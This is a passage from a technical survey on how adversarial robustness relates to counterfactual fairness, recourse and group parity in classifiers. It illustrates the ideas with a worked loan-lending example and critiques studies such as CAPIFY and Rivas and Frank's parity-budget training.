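Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove that counterfactual fairness in their model is equivalent to a stricter form of demographic parity. The model has a hidden variable $V$, such as a student's ability, that is independent of group membership $S$ and can be recovered exactly from the features and $S$. The features also contain noise, such as the effect of a distracting neighbour during homework. To compute a counterfactual, they keep $V$, change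 $S$ and redraw the noise. The counterfactual decision then has the same distribution as the decisions for real people with that $V$ and the new $S$. Counterfactual fairness therefore holds exactly when both groups have the same distribution of decisions at each value of $V$.

Ordinary demographic parity is weaker. Suppose $V$ is high for half of each group and low for the other half. A lender could approve 80% of high-$V$ and 20% of low-$V$ people in one group, and 50% of both in the other group. Half of each group gets a loan, but people with the same $V$ have different chances depending on their group.

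The conditional version is practical because methods for demographic parity can be applied within narrow ranges of $V$ to correct an existing predictor without retraining it. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness of their method shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ samples, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data. The equivalence still requires causal knowledge, since they assume that the rule for recovering $V$ is known. In the loan example, the two income equations give different rules. With $V=U_1$, one equation matches the applicant who earns 0.9 with people with $S=0$ who earn 0.3, and the other matches the same applicant with those who earn 0.7.

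## What robustness implies about counterfactual fairness, and what it does not

A certificate guarantees the same decision for every point within some distance of a person's features. It therefore covers the person's counterfactual twin only if the twin's features lie within that distance.

### Robustness without counterfactual fairness

The lender in the last section approves everyone whose income and savings, in units of 100,000 dollars, add up to more than 1. The applicant with $S=1$, an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.6 has a margin of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.354. But the twin at (0.3, 0.3) is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.671$, and the lender refuses the twin.

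A larger radius would be enough. Another applicant with $S=1$, an income of 1.3 and savings of 1.0 has a radius of 0.919, and the twin at (0.7, 0.7) lies inside it. If the attribute has more than two values, the radius has to exceed the distance to the farthest twin. This test can miss people whom the lender treats fairly, because the certified radius is calculated for the worst direction in which the features could move. Moving to the twin lowers the margin by 0.9, so anyone with $S=1$ and a margin above 0.9 gets the same decision as their twin, but the certified radius reaches the twin only if the margin is above 0.949.

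Even an infinite certified radius does not guarantee counterfactual fairness if the classifier receives $S$ as an input and the certificate covers only continuous features. For example, if a lender approves everyone with $S=1$ and refuses everyone with $S=0$, its decisions are robust to any change in income or savings. They all violate counterfactual fairness, however, because changing an applicant's $S$ would reverse the decision.

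If $S$ is not an input, a gradient bound of $L$ also limits the gap between twins' scores to $L$ times the distance between them. Suppose the original lender approves applicants at random with probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$, whose gradient has a length of at most $\sqrt2/4$. The chances of the first applicant and the twin can then differ by at most 23.7 percentage points. Their actual chances are 62.2% and 40.1%. To guarantee a gap of at most five points, the lender would need an $L$ of about 0.075. Two applicants whose features differ by 100,000 dollars could then have chances at most 7.5 points apart, however relevant the difference is. Counterfactual fairness is less restrictive here, because it only requires that the score not change in the direction of the attribute's effect, (0.6, 0.3).

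### Counterfactual fairness without robustness

Suppose the lender uses the margin $X_2-0.5X_1-0.149$ instead. It equals $U_2-0.149$, so a person and their twin always have the same margin. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.6), the margin is 0.001 and the gradient has length 1.118, so the decision boundary is 0.0009 away. This applicant would lose the loan by earning 40 dollars more and saving 80 dollars less.

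This applicant could just be unlucky, since every useful classifier has some people near its boundary. But a classifier can also be counterfactually fair to everyone and robust for no one. For example, a lender could compute $U_2$ and approve an applicant if the number of whole hundreds of dollars in it is even. Twins have the same $U_2$, so they get the same decision, yet everyone's $U_2$ is within 50 dollars of a value that would reverse the decision.

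Ehyaei and colleagues, who introduced the causal perturbation set, give a simpler counterexample. In their model, $S$ affects no other feature and the classifier ignores $S$. Counterfactual fairness then holds no matter how close people are to the decision boundary.

### A condition that implies both

The same researchers prove that one can get both properties from Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition by using the causal distance $d$, which compares people's noise terms and ignores $S$. Suppose that for all pairs of people

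$$|f(v)-f(w)|\le L\,d(v,w).$$

Twins have the same noise terms, so the distance between them is zero and their margins must be equal. This gives counterfactual fairness. The earlier argument for gradient bounds also works with this distance. If $f(v)$ is positive, the decision therefore stays the same for everyone less than $f(v)/L$ away from $v$, which gives robustness.

Only the second result needs a minimum margin. The last section's fair margin, $1.5U_1+U_2-0.55$, satisfies the condition with $L=1.803$. The applicant and the twin both have a margin of 0.05, so they are certain to get the same decision, but that decision is guaranteed not to change only up to a causal distance of 0.028. Applying the condition directly to yes/no decisions does not avoid this problem, because only a classifier that gives everyone the same decision could satisfy it.

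The robustness is also measured in the causal distance, which suits real changes in a person's life because they affect other features too. The ordinary distance is better for errors in the record. If a clerk types an income that is 0.1 too high, recorded savings stay the same, so $U_1$ appears to rise by 0.1 and $U_2$ to fall by 0.05. The causal distance is 0.112, close to the size of the mistake. But if each extra dollar of income raised savings by 20 dollars instead of 50 cents, a causal radius of 0.1 would cover typing errors of only about 500 dollars.

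The two properties together imply the condition, but neither does alone. If twins always have equal margins and the bound $L$ holds between people with the same $S$, we can compare $v$ with someone who has a different $S$ by replacing that person with their twin who has the same $S$ as $v$. The replacement changes neither the margin nor the causal distance, so the bound for people with the same $S$ applies.

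### The band of unfair decisions

When the causal model and the classifier are both linear, we can calculate exactly whose decision would change with the attribute $S$. Let $c$ be the total change in the margin when $S$ goes from 0 to 1. For the original lender, this change is 0.6 through income and 0.3 through savings, so $c=0.9$. A person with $S=1$ and margin $f$ has a twin with margin $f-0.9$, so the two get different decisions if $f$ is between 0 and 0.9. A person with $S=0$ gets a different decision from their twin if $f$ is between −0.9 and 0.

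These people form a band along the decision boundary, with approved people with $S=1$ on one side and refused people with $S=0$ on the other. Its half-width is

$$\frac{|c|}{\|\nabla f\|_*}=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt2}=0.636.$$

Some people this close to the boundary get the same decision as their twin. A refused person with $S=1$ has a twin with an even lower margin, and an approved person with $S=0$ has a twin with an even higher one.

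A band of this width can contain many people. If $U_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $U_2$ between 0 and 0.5, changing the attribute would change the decision for 49% of the population.

The band widens if the decision must also stay the same throughout the causal perturbation set of radius Δ. Changing the noise terms by Δ can move the margin by $1.803\Delta$, so each group's part of the band grows by $1.803\Delta/\sqrt2 \approx 1.275\Delta$ at each edge. At Δ = 0.1, the part for $S=1$ reaches 0.764 into the approved side and 0.127 into the refused side. The share of the population affected rises to 62%.

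Ehyaei and colleagues call the whole widened band the unfair area, but the name does not fit the added part very well. People in the added part get the same decision as their twins and are included only because someone close to them or their twin gets a different decision, which is an ordinary lack of robustness.

The original band disappears if $c=0$. Otherwise, a classifier can be fair to everyone only if nobody is in the band. The added part remains even when $c=0$, since any linear classifier that uses the features has a boundary with points close to it. The paper also claims that a classifier with $c=0$ relies only on features that $S$ does not influence. This is too strong, because the effects of $S$ on different features can cancel. For example, $S$ influences both features in the margin $X_2-0.5X_1-0.149$, but its total effect on the margin is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.

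Changing decisions after training can also remove the original band. Each person is their twin's twin, so approving all the refused people in the band makes every pair of twins agree. For the lender, this means lowering the threshold by 0.9 for people with $S=0$, which gives the margin $X_1+X_2-0.9S-0.1$. Refusing all the approved people in the band also works, and gives $X_1+X_2-0.9S-1$. In the population above, the first change approves 99% of each group and the second approves 50%. Both are counterfactually fair, so the lender needs another reason to choose between them.

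### Robust individual fairness

Robustness implies more about fairness if it also requires correct predictions for similar people. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, define such a condition. Let $v$ be a person with true label $y$, and let $D$ measure the distance between outputs. A classifier $h$ satisfies robust individual fairness at $v$ with tolerance ε if

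$$D(y,h(v'+\delta))\le\varepsilon$$

for every person $v'$ similar to $v$, including $v$, and every allowed perturbation δ. Li and colleagues study text, so their similar people differ in words such as "he" and "she", and their perturbations replace words with synonyms. The proof also works for continuous features.

Setting $v'=v$ gives ordinary robustness, with an error of at most ε. For fairness, the triangle inequality gives

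$$D(h(v+\delta),h(v'+\delta))\le D(h(v+\delta),y)+D(y,h(v'+\delta))\le2\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions. If a student's true grade is 70 and ε is 5, a model could predict 65 for that student and 75 for a similar student. The factor is unnecessary when the output is the probability of a yes and $D$ is the absolute difference, because the true label is then 0 or 1. Both errors are therefore in the same direction, and the two predictions differ by at most ε.

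The theorem requires $D$ to satisfy the triangle inequality. Li and colleagues suggest cross-entropy as an example, but cross-entropy does not satisfy it. Suppose the true label is "yes" and the classifier gives two similar people a probability of 0.9 each. The cross-entropy between each prediction and the label is 0.105, so the theorem would limit the distance between the two predictions to 0.211. But the cross-entropy between the two predictions is 0.325, even though they are identical.

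A more important assumption is that similar people have the same true label. This is reasonable for one of Li and colleagues' tasks, identifying a person's profession from a biography, since changing "he" to "she" does not change the profession. It is less reasonable for loans, because if discrimination lowers the twin's income, the twin may actually be more likely to default. If the applicant would repay and the twin would not, any classifier that treats them alike is wrong about one of them.

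In the other direction, suppose again that $v$ and $v'$ have the same true label. If the error for $v$ is at most ε and the outputs for $v$ and $v'$ differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them, then the error for $v'$ is at most ε plus $K$ times that distance. The causal distance between twins is zero, so if that is the distance used, an accurate prediction for a person is equally accurate for their twin.

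### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

Many lenders tell refused applicants what to change to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Robustness can make recourse harder. The refused twin at (0.3, 0.3) has a margin of −0.4, so the refusal is robust up to a distance of 0.283. The certificate also proves that no change in income and savings smaller than that will get the twin a loan.

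Suppose the lender advises the twin to earn more. Each extra dollar of income also adds 50 cents to savings, so the sum of income and savings rises by 1.50 dollars. An increase in income of 0.4/1.5, or about 26,700 dollars, brings the twin just to the boundary. If an unexpected bill then reduces the twin's savings by 1,000 dollars, the lender will refuse the loan again. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a bank in this position must either grant a loan it expects to fail or break its promise to someone who followed its advice.

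They prove that the cheapest advice always has this weakness under three assumptions:

- Larger changes cost strictly more.
- If a person can make a change, they can also make a smaller change of the same kind.
- The causal model has additive noise.

Suppose an applicant is advised to make the smallest change that would get them approved. A slightly reduced version of that change would leave them refused. Someone who starts slightly further from approval and makes the full change ends up where the applicant would have been after the reduced one, and is also refused. With additive noise, such a person exists arbitrarily close to the applicant.

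Robust advice has to work for everyone in a chosen set around the applicant. For a causal radius of 0.1, the lender has to allow for a fall of 0.18 in the margin. To be protected against bad luck, the twin then needs an increase of about 38,700 dollars instead of 26,700.

Sometimes no robust advice exists, even if every refused applicant could get a loan. In the extreme case of the lender who counts hundreds of dollars, a refused applicant needs to change their savings by at most about 50 dollars. But the approved ranges of $U_2$ are only 100 dollars wide, so no advice works for everyone within 100 dollars of the applicant. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note, robust advice requires at least one point that the classifier approves robustly. Even if such a point exists, there may be no robust advice, because the applicant may be unable to change the features that matter.

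### When robust advice is fair

*Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) connects robust advice to individual fairness, which here means that similar people should get similar advice. The paper's measure of distance between people ignores protected attributes, as the causal perturbation set does, so every set of people similar to a given person includes that person's counterfactual twins. Robust advice works for everyone in the set, so the lender can give the person and the twins the same advice.

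However, the same advice can be unnecessarily demanding for some of them. Take a refused applicant with $S=1$, an income of 70,000 dollars and savings of 25,000. The twin earns 10,000 and has a debt of 5,000. The applicant needs to earn 3,300 dollars more, and the twin 63,300 more. Telling both to earn 63,300 more would work for both, but it is about 19 times what the applicant needs. The lender could instead tell both to earn 73,300 dollars a year, which also works for both but takes far more effort for the twin. Robustness therefore makes advice fair only if the distance ignores $S$, the causal model is right, and "fair" means that the same advice works for both.

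A counterfactually fair classifier solves this problem in the linear example. The margin $X_1+X_2-0.9S-0.55$ is the same for twins and rises equally fast with their incomes, so the smallest change they could be advised to make is the same too. This does not hold in every causal model. Suppose income equals $U_1$ for people with $S=0$ and $2U_1$ for people with $S=1$, and a lender refuses everyone whose $U_1$ is below 0.5. Twins always get the same decision, but at $U_1=0.4$, the person with $S=0$ earns 40,000 dollars and needs 10,000 more to be approved, while the twin earns 80,000 and needs 20,000 more.

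von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, conclude that fair recourse and fair prediction are complementary, so achieving one doesn't make the other unnecessary. They propose separate criteria for recourse that include the effects of an action on other features. They also ask whether changing society would sometimes be better than constraining the classifier. In the last example, the unequal effort comes from how $S$ affects income.

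Requiring similar advice for similar people can also conflict with requiring advice that works. Kaddour and colleagues cite a proof that explanation methods cannot in general meet both requirements, if "similar" means that the advice varies continuously with a person's features. Suppose a classifier uses one feature and approves values below −1 or above 1, and nobody can change the feature by more than 1.2. A person at −0.9 has to move down and a person at 0.9 has to move up. If the advice varies continuously between them, somebody in the middle must be told to change nothing, even though they could get approved by moving either way. Linear classifiers avoid this conflict because the same direction helps everyone.

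### Robustness to a change in the population

All the results so far concern changes to one person's features. Researchers also call a classifier robust if it stays accurate when the population changes, which is a different property. A certificate for a chest X-ray shows that small changes to the image will not alter the diagnosis, but the network may still be using signs of the patient's sex. If most pneumonia patients in the training data were women, relying on those signs could cause errors in a hospital where most pneumonia patients are men.

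Makar and D'Amour study this case in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (2022). In their causal model, disease and sex both affect the image but not each other. The proportion of women among ill patients and among healthy patients can vary between populations, while the overall disease rate and the way the image depends on disease and sex stay the same. A predictor is risk invariant if its average loss is the same in all such populations.

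They prove that a fairness condition called separation is enough for this. Separation requires predictions to have the same distribution for men and women with the same true diagnosis, which is a stronger form of equalised odds. In the proof, they write the average loss as a weighted average over groups. Suppose the loss on ill patients is 0.1 for women and 0.5 for men. The average is 0.14 if 90% of ill patients are women, and 0.46 if only 10% are. Under separation, the two losses are equal, so the proportion of women has no effect on the average.

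Demographic parity conflicts with robustness in this model. The best risk-invariant predictor uses only the part of the image that the disease affects. If women have pneumonia more often, it predicts pneumonia more often for women, and equalising the prediction rates for men and women would make it less accurate. In other causal models, where the sensitive attribute affects the features and those features cause the outcome, demographic parity can be compatible with the best risk-invariant predictor. Makar and D'Amour report that Veitch and colleagues proved this for a related form of robustness.

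The causal graph also determines which group condition matches counterfactual fairness. In the setting of Anthis and Veitch, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the features that the attribute does not cause. For two of the three kinds of flawed data listed in the last section, the condition they match to counterfactual fairness depends on how that part is related to the attribute. If nothing in the data links the two, the condition is demographic parity. If every link runs through the outcome, it is equalised odds.

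Such a link can come from how people enter the dataset. Suppose a hospital has laboratory results mainly for patients who are ill or wealthy. A poor patient in the data is then more likely to be ill than a wealthy one, even if illness and wealth are unrelated in the population. Signs of illness therefore correlate with wealth in the data, but not among patients with the same diagnosis.

Anthis and Veitch also show when counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy in an unbiased population. They assume that the attribute and the outcome are linked only because of how people entered the training data. If entry depended on the attribute and the other features, the counterfactually fair predictor that performs best on the training data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the unbiased population. The same is true if entry depended on the attribute and the outcome, provided that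 the outcome is equally common in the training data and the unbiased population.

In a test of the second case on the Adult income data with a simulated attribute, an ordinary predictor was more accurate than the fair one on the biased data (87.7% versus 86.1%). The fair predictor was more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% versus 85.7%).

The theorem does not cover errors in the outcome, such as when the police record crimes more often for one group, because training then fits the wrong labels. In a test with such errors, the fair predictor still did better on the unbiased data, with 82.0% compared with 80.3%. But a predictor trained on the unbiased data reached 86.7%, so removing the attribute's influence recovered only part of the loss.

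## Training for robustness and counterfactual fairness together

A fairness condition based on the causal distance implies both robustness and counterfactual fairness, but ordinary training does not optimize for it. Ehyaei and colleagues, who introduced the causal perturbation set, also proposed CAPIFY, a training method intended to achieve both properties. It assumes that the designer knows the causal model.

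### The penalties in CAPIFY

CAPIFY starts from adversarial training on the causal perturbation set of radius Δ around each person $v$. This training minimises the average over people of the largest loss in each person's set, using the label of $v$ for every point in the set.

Since the set is made up of neighbourhoods around the person and their twins, the worst loss in it is the largest of the neighbourhoods' worst losses. Let $\ell_s(\delta)$ be the loss after adding δ to the continuous noise terms of the twin with attribute $s$. The argument behind the local linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues then gives

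$$\ell_s(\delta)\le\ell_s(0)+\Delta\|\nabla\ell_s(0)\|_*+\gamma_s(\Delta),$$

where $\gamma_s(\Delta)$ is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within distance Δ of the twin. Taking the largest right side over all the twins bounds the loss on the whole set.

For example, suppose that the applicant with $S=1$, an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.6 should get the loan. The cross-entropy loss is 0.474 for the applicant, whose margin is 0.5, and 0.913 for the twin, whose margin is −0.4. At Δ = 0.1, the gradient term at the twin is 0.108 and the gap is 0.004. Adding these to the twin's loss, which makes up most of the total, gives an upper bound of 1.025 on the losses in the set. The true maximum is the same to three decimals.

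CAPIFY minimises a simpler sum:

$$\ell(v)+\mu_1\max_s\ell(v_s)+\mu_2\,\gamma(\Delta,v)+\mu_3\|\nabla\ell(v)\|_*.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss at the worst twin, which pushes the classifier to give every twin the person's own label. The last two terms penalise curvature and steepness in the continuous features.

This sum differs from the bound in two ways. CAPIFY measures the gap and the gradient only at the person, so the loss can still rise steeply near a twin. The formula also leaves out the factor Δ in front of the gradient. With $\mu_3=1$ and Δ = 0.05, the gradient penalty has 20 times the weight it has in the bound, which may reduce accuracy.

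The second term also assumes that a person and their twin deserve the same label, which may be false for loans.

### Results on six datasets

Ehyaei and colleagues trained classifiers on two real datasets (Adult and the COMPAS data on reoffending), a semi-synthetic loan dataset and three synthetic ones, with 100 random seeds for each. They used networks with three hidden layers on four datasets and logistic regression on the other two. The table compares CAPIFY with ordinary training. "Unfair" is the percentage of people who get a different decision from a twin. "Non-robust" is the percentage whose decision can change within a radius of 0.05 when $S$ stays fixed.

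| Data | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: CAPIFY | Unfair: ordinary | Unfair: CAPIFY | Non-robust: ordinary | Non-robust: CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80 | 78 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| COMPAS | 68 | 63 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Loan | 85 | 70 | 35 | 22 | 23 | 14 |
| Synthetic, $S$ affects no feature | 72 | 72 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic, linear | 68 | 62 | 43 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 71 | 45 | 54 | 36 | 41 | 24 |

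CAPIFY nearly eliminated counterfactual unfairness on the real datasets, as measured using the assumed causal models. It did not make the classifiers more robust on those datasets, though 96% of decisions were already stable at this small radius. It improved both properties on three of the other datasets.

Accuracy was 15 points lower than with ordinary training on the loan data and 26 points lower on the nonlinear data. Ehyaei and colleagues describe it as slightly lower, which is fair for Adult but not for these two datasets. A classifier that gave everyone the more common of the two labels would be right at least half the time, so it would have beaten CAPIFY's 45% on the nonlinear data while being perfectly fair and robust. Accuracy also understates the loss on COMPAS, where the Matthews correlation (0 for random guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) fell from 0.35 to 0.25.

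The linear data show how much better a classifier could have done. Their equations are

$$X_1=2S+U_1,\qquad X_2=S-X_1+U_2,$$

where $S$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise terms are standard normal. The probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-(X_1+X_2)})$, and $X_1+X_2=S+U_2$. Consider the rule that approves everyone for whom $X_1+X_2-S$ is above −0.5. It depends only on $U_2$, so it is counterfactually fair to everyone. From the equations, one can calculate that it is about 68% accurate and that about 4% of people are within a causal distance of 0.05 of its boundary. CAPIFY did worse on all three measures, although the logistic regression it trained could have represented this rule exactly.

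Ehyaei and colleagues gave all the penalties a weight of 1 and trained for only ten epochs, so better settings might have closed the gap. But a designer who knows the causal model can more simply use Kusner and colleagues' construction, which guarantees counterfactual fairness without a penalty by giving the classifier only the noise terms. A gradient bound on that classifier would then certify its robustness in the causal distance. Ehyaei and colleagues did not include this approach among their baselines.

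Adversarial training directly on the causal perturbation set left the unfair share on Adult at 18% and lowered it only to 10% on COMPAS. The gradient search may never have reached the twins, which would explain this. The local linearity penalty alone, which does not use the causal model, raised the unfair share on COMPAS to 32%. CAPIFY's fairness therefore probably comes mainly from its explicit penalty on the worst twin.

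CAPIFY gives no certificate, and Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that the trained classifier isn't guaranteed to be individually fair. If the causal model is known, one can check any particular person by running the classifier once for each value of $S$, but new people may still be classified differently from their twins. The causal models for Adult and COMPAS came from a published causal graph, and the researchers used the same models to train the classifiers and to measure their fairness. The results therefore don't show how fair the classifiers would be if those models were wrong.

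### Learning the causal distance

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi tried to remove the need for a known causal model by learning the causal distance from labelled pairs of people. Their method uses the fact that a causal distance depends only on the noise terms of the non-sensitive features. A neural network maps each person to a point, and training adjusts the map until the distances between points agree with the labels. If this works, the network has learned to recover the noise terms, up to changes that leave the distances the same.

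They compared three kinds of label:

- The exact distance between two people.
- Whether two people are within a chosen radius of each other. Training pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until their distance exceeds the radius.
- Which of two people is closer to a third.

The table shows how well the learned distances classified pairs of people as within the radius or not, averaged over the experiments. The last two columns are for networks given the "structure", which is the number of noise terms and the formula for the distance between them. A false negative is a similar pair that the learned distance classifies as dissimilar.

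| Labels | Accuracy, structure known (%) | Accuracy, structure unknown (%) | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 98.3 | 88.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Similar or not | 84.5 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Which is closer | 76.3 | 70.8 | 22.6 | 10.9 |

Exact distances work best, but people could rarely supply them. Yes-or-no labels are more realistic, and almost all their errors are false positives, which reduce accuracy somewhat by making the classifier treat two people alike when it need not. The rarer false negatives leave similar pairs unprotected.

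The third kind of label performs poorly partly because it has no scale. Multiplying every distance by ten changes none of the comparisons, so these labels alone cannot determine who is within a radius of 0.2. On Adult, the typical error in the learned distance was 0.46 at that radius. Penalizing correlation between the coordinates of the learned points raised average accuracy with these labels from 66.9% to 76.3%. The paper also recommends deeper networks for these labels, but in its own comparison, accuracy was 64.2% with five layers and 54.3% with 14.

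ECAPIFY, a variant of CAPIFY, uses the learned distance to estimate each person's twins. Unlike CAPIFY, it also measures the gradient and the linearity gap at every twin. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi report that it reduced unfairness about as much as CAPIFY, and more than ordinary or adversarial training.

The researchers found no suitable real dataset, so they computed the labels for the pairs from an assumed causal model rather than having people label them. The experiments show that a network can recover a causal distance from consistent labels generated by that distance. Human judgements would contain errors and disagreements, and might not match any causal model.

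Designers of text classifiers can sometimes write an input's counterfactual directly. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They adapted logit pairing, a robustness method that penalises the difference between the scores of an input and its attacked version. For each training comment, they replaced identity words at random and penalised the difference between the scores of the original and the altered comment. This needs no gradient with respect to the input, since the possible replacements form a finite list. CAPIFY's twin penalty differs in comparing the twin's score with a label instead of the person's own score. Logit pairing reduced the differences without harming the classifier's performance, but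 its effects on group fairness varied. Because "gay" is a common insult and "straight" is not, replacing an identity word can change whether a comment is toxic, so Garg and colleagues also tested a version that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

### What robust training alone does to fairness

Ordinary adversarial training can make counterfactual unfairness much worse. On the linear data, it raised the unfair share from 43% to 90% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 59%. This is probably because a small perturbation cannot change the binary attribute $S$, so relying on $S$ makes a classifier more robust to such perturbations. A classifier that used only $S$ would be about 60% accurate and unfair to everyone, which is close to the measured result. But on the loan data, adversarial training lowered the unfair share from 35% to 27%, and on Adult it made no difference.

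Other studies compare groups instead of twins. Nanda and colleagues (2021) examined whether classifiers show robustness bias, meaning that some protected groups are easier to attack than others. In the loan example, suppose again that $U_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $U_2$ between 0 and 0.5. A change of 0.1 in income and savings could then flip the original lender's decision for 19% of people with $S=0$ but only 4% of those with $S=1$, most of whom are far above the threshold. With the counterfactually fair margin $X_1+X_2-0.9S-0.55$, the figure is 18% in both groups. The fair margin equalises robustness here almost entirely by making the advantaged group's decisions less stable.

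Xu and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training can produce large gaps in accuracy and robustness between output classes. Rivas and Frank stress that work of this kind equalises performance across labels, not protected attributes. An image classifier that performs much worse on cats than on trucks has a defect, but it is not discriminating against a group of people. The distinction is less clear when the labels are "grant" and "refuse", because groups usually differ in how often each label is correct. Sooksatra and Rivas reported in 2021 that adversarial training on the Adult dataset increased a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds.

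The same classifiers can also rank differently on robustness and fairness. Li and colleagues compared four language models on text altered without changing its meaning. DistilBERT had the highest robustness score, 0.717, but only the third-highest fairness score. DeBERTa-v3 was third on robustness and fourth on fairness, but first on a measure that requires both properties to hold for the same pair of texts. The fairness scores ranged only from 0.972 to 0.977, so these rankings could easily change. Even so, the results show that separate averages for robustness and fairness are not enough to determine how often a classifier satisfies both at once.

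### Adding a parity budget

Rivas and Frank trained classifiers on the Adult dataset to resist attacks while limiting the difference in predictions between men and women. They measured two gaps. The parity gap is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the share of women, which is zero under demographic parity. The opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people who actually have a high income. The classifiers did not receive sex as an input.

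Their method requires the average predicted probabilities for men and women, computed on attacked training examples, to satisfy

$$(\bar p_{\text{men}}-\bar p_{\text{women}})^2\le\tau.$$

The budget, τ, limits how far the averages may differ. At τ = 0.015, they may differ by up to 12.2 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the program increases the weight on the constraint if the classifier violates it and reduces the weight if the difference is below the limit. The budget applies to probabilities, so it does not guarantee a limit on the gap in yes/no predictions.

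The table gives averages over three random splits. "Attacked" means PGD at ε = 0.3 on the six numerical fields. Accuracy is balanced accuracy. The gaps are in percentage points and are positive when the rate is higher for men.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, unaltered | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
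| Logistic regression | ordinary | 76.5 | 64.1 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression | adversarial | 74.0 | 71.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Logistic regression | adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Neural network | ordinary | 78.3 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Neural network | adversarial | 77.5 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Neural network | adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

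Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the parity gap but left the original gap almost unchanged, and it widened the logistic regression's opportunity gap by about five points. The budget halved the parity gap, and both classifiers remained more accurate under attack than after ordinary training. This accuracy advantage depends on the budget. At τ = 0.005, the logistic regression's parity gap under attack fell to 0.3 points, but its accuracy fell to 59.0%, below that of ordinary training.

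Tightening the budget also reversed the opportunity gap. At τ = 0.005, the attacked classifiers correctly identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, by 20 percentage points for the logistic regression and 23 for the neural network. This can happen whenever the groups have different rates of high income. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and a classifier predicts a high income for 20% of each group. Even if it always picks real high earners first, it identifies all of the high-earning women but only two thirds of the high-earning men.

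Rivas and Frank show that the budget narrowed the gap between men and women mostly by lowering predictions for men. For the logistic regression on unaltered data, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by 1.0.

The opportunity gap varied by about five points between splits, so the budget at which it reverses is uncertain. The study did not include a classifier trained with a parity budget but without adversarial training, so it cannot show whether robust training makes parity easier or harder to achieve. The training attack also took only ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a field by at most 0.1, a third of the distance allowed in the strongest test.

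The study uses no causal model and does not measure counterfactual fairness. But in the simple causal models where counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, a parity gap of nine or ten points would rule out counterfactual fairness.

### Training on counterfactual explanations

In research on explanations, a "counterfactual" is a changed version of an input that gets a different decision, such as a refused applicant's file with the income raised. The sensitive attribute need not change. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates these counterfactuals during training and uses them to make a classifier both more robust and easier to explain.

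For a sample of training inputs, the program picks another class and changes the input by gradient descent until the network assigns it to that class with enough confidence. A penalty then raises the network's score for a real example of that class and lowers it for the generated one, until the changes that flip a decision lead to realistic inputs. The program also takes the last point in the search at which every feature is still within ε of its starting value, and trains the network to give that point the original label. Because the search already produces these points, the adversarial examples require almost no extra computation.

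Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, using one-step attacks and PGD to measure robustness. They report that robustness improved in every case compared with ordinary training. They call this a welcome by-product and do not claim to match specialised robust networks.

The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. When the program compares a generated input with a real one, it sets the protected feature to the same value in both. Training then doesn't reward the network for using age to make its explanations realistic, so the network has to rely on other features. For linear classifiers, under assumptions that include uncorrelated features within each class, Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this reduces the relative weight on the protected feature. With such features held fixed, the average change needed to get a different decision was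 about 18% smaller than after ordinary training. Results ranged from a 66% reduction on one credit dataset to increases of 18% on another and 35% on MNIST. Altmeyer and colleagues explain the MNIST increase by noting that tiny adversarial changes are enough to flip the ordinary network's decisions.

Sensitivity to the protected features fell on eight datasets but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the credit dataset with the 66% reduction. Even where sensitivity fell, the classifier may be no closer to counterfactual fairness, because the method treats features one at a time and ignores how they affect each other. If age affects savings, a classifier that relies less on age and more on savings may treat a person and their counterfactual twin more differently than before.
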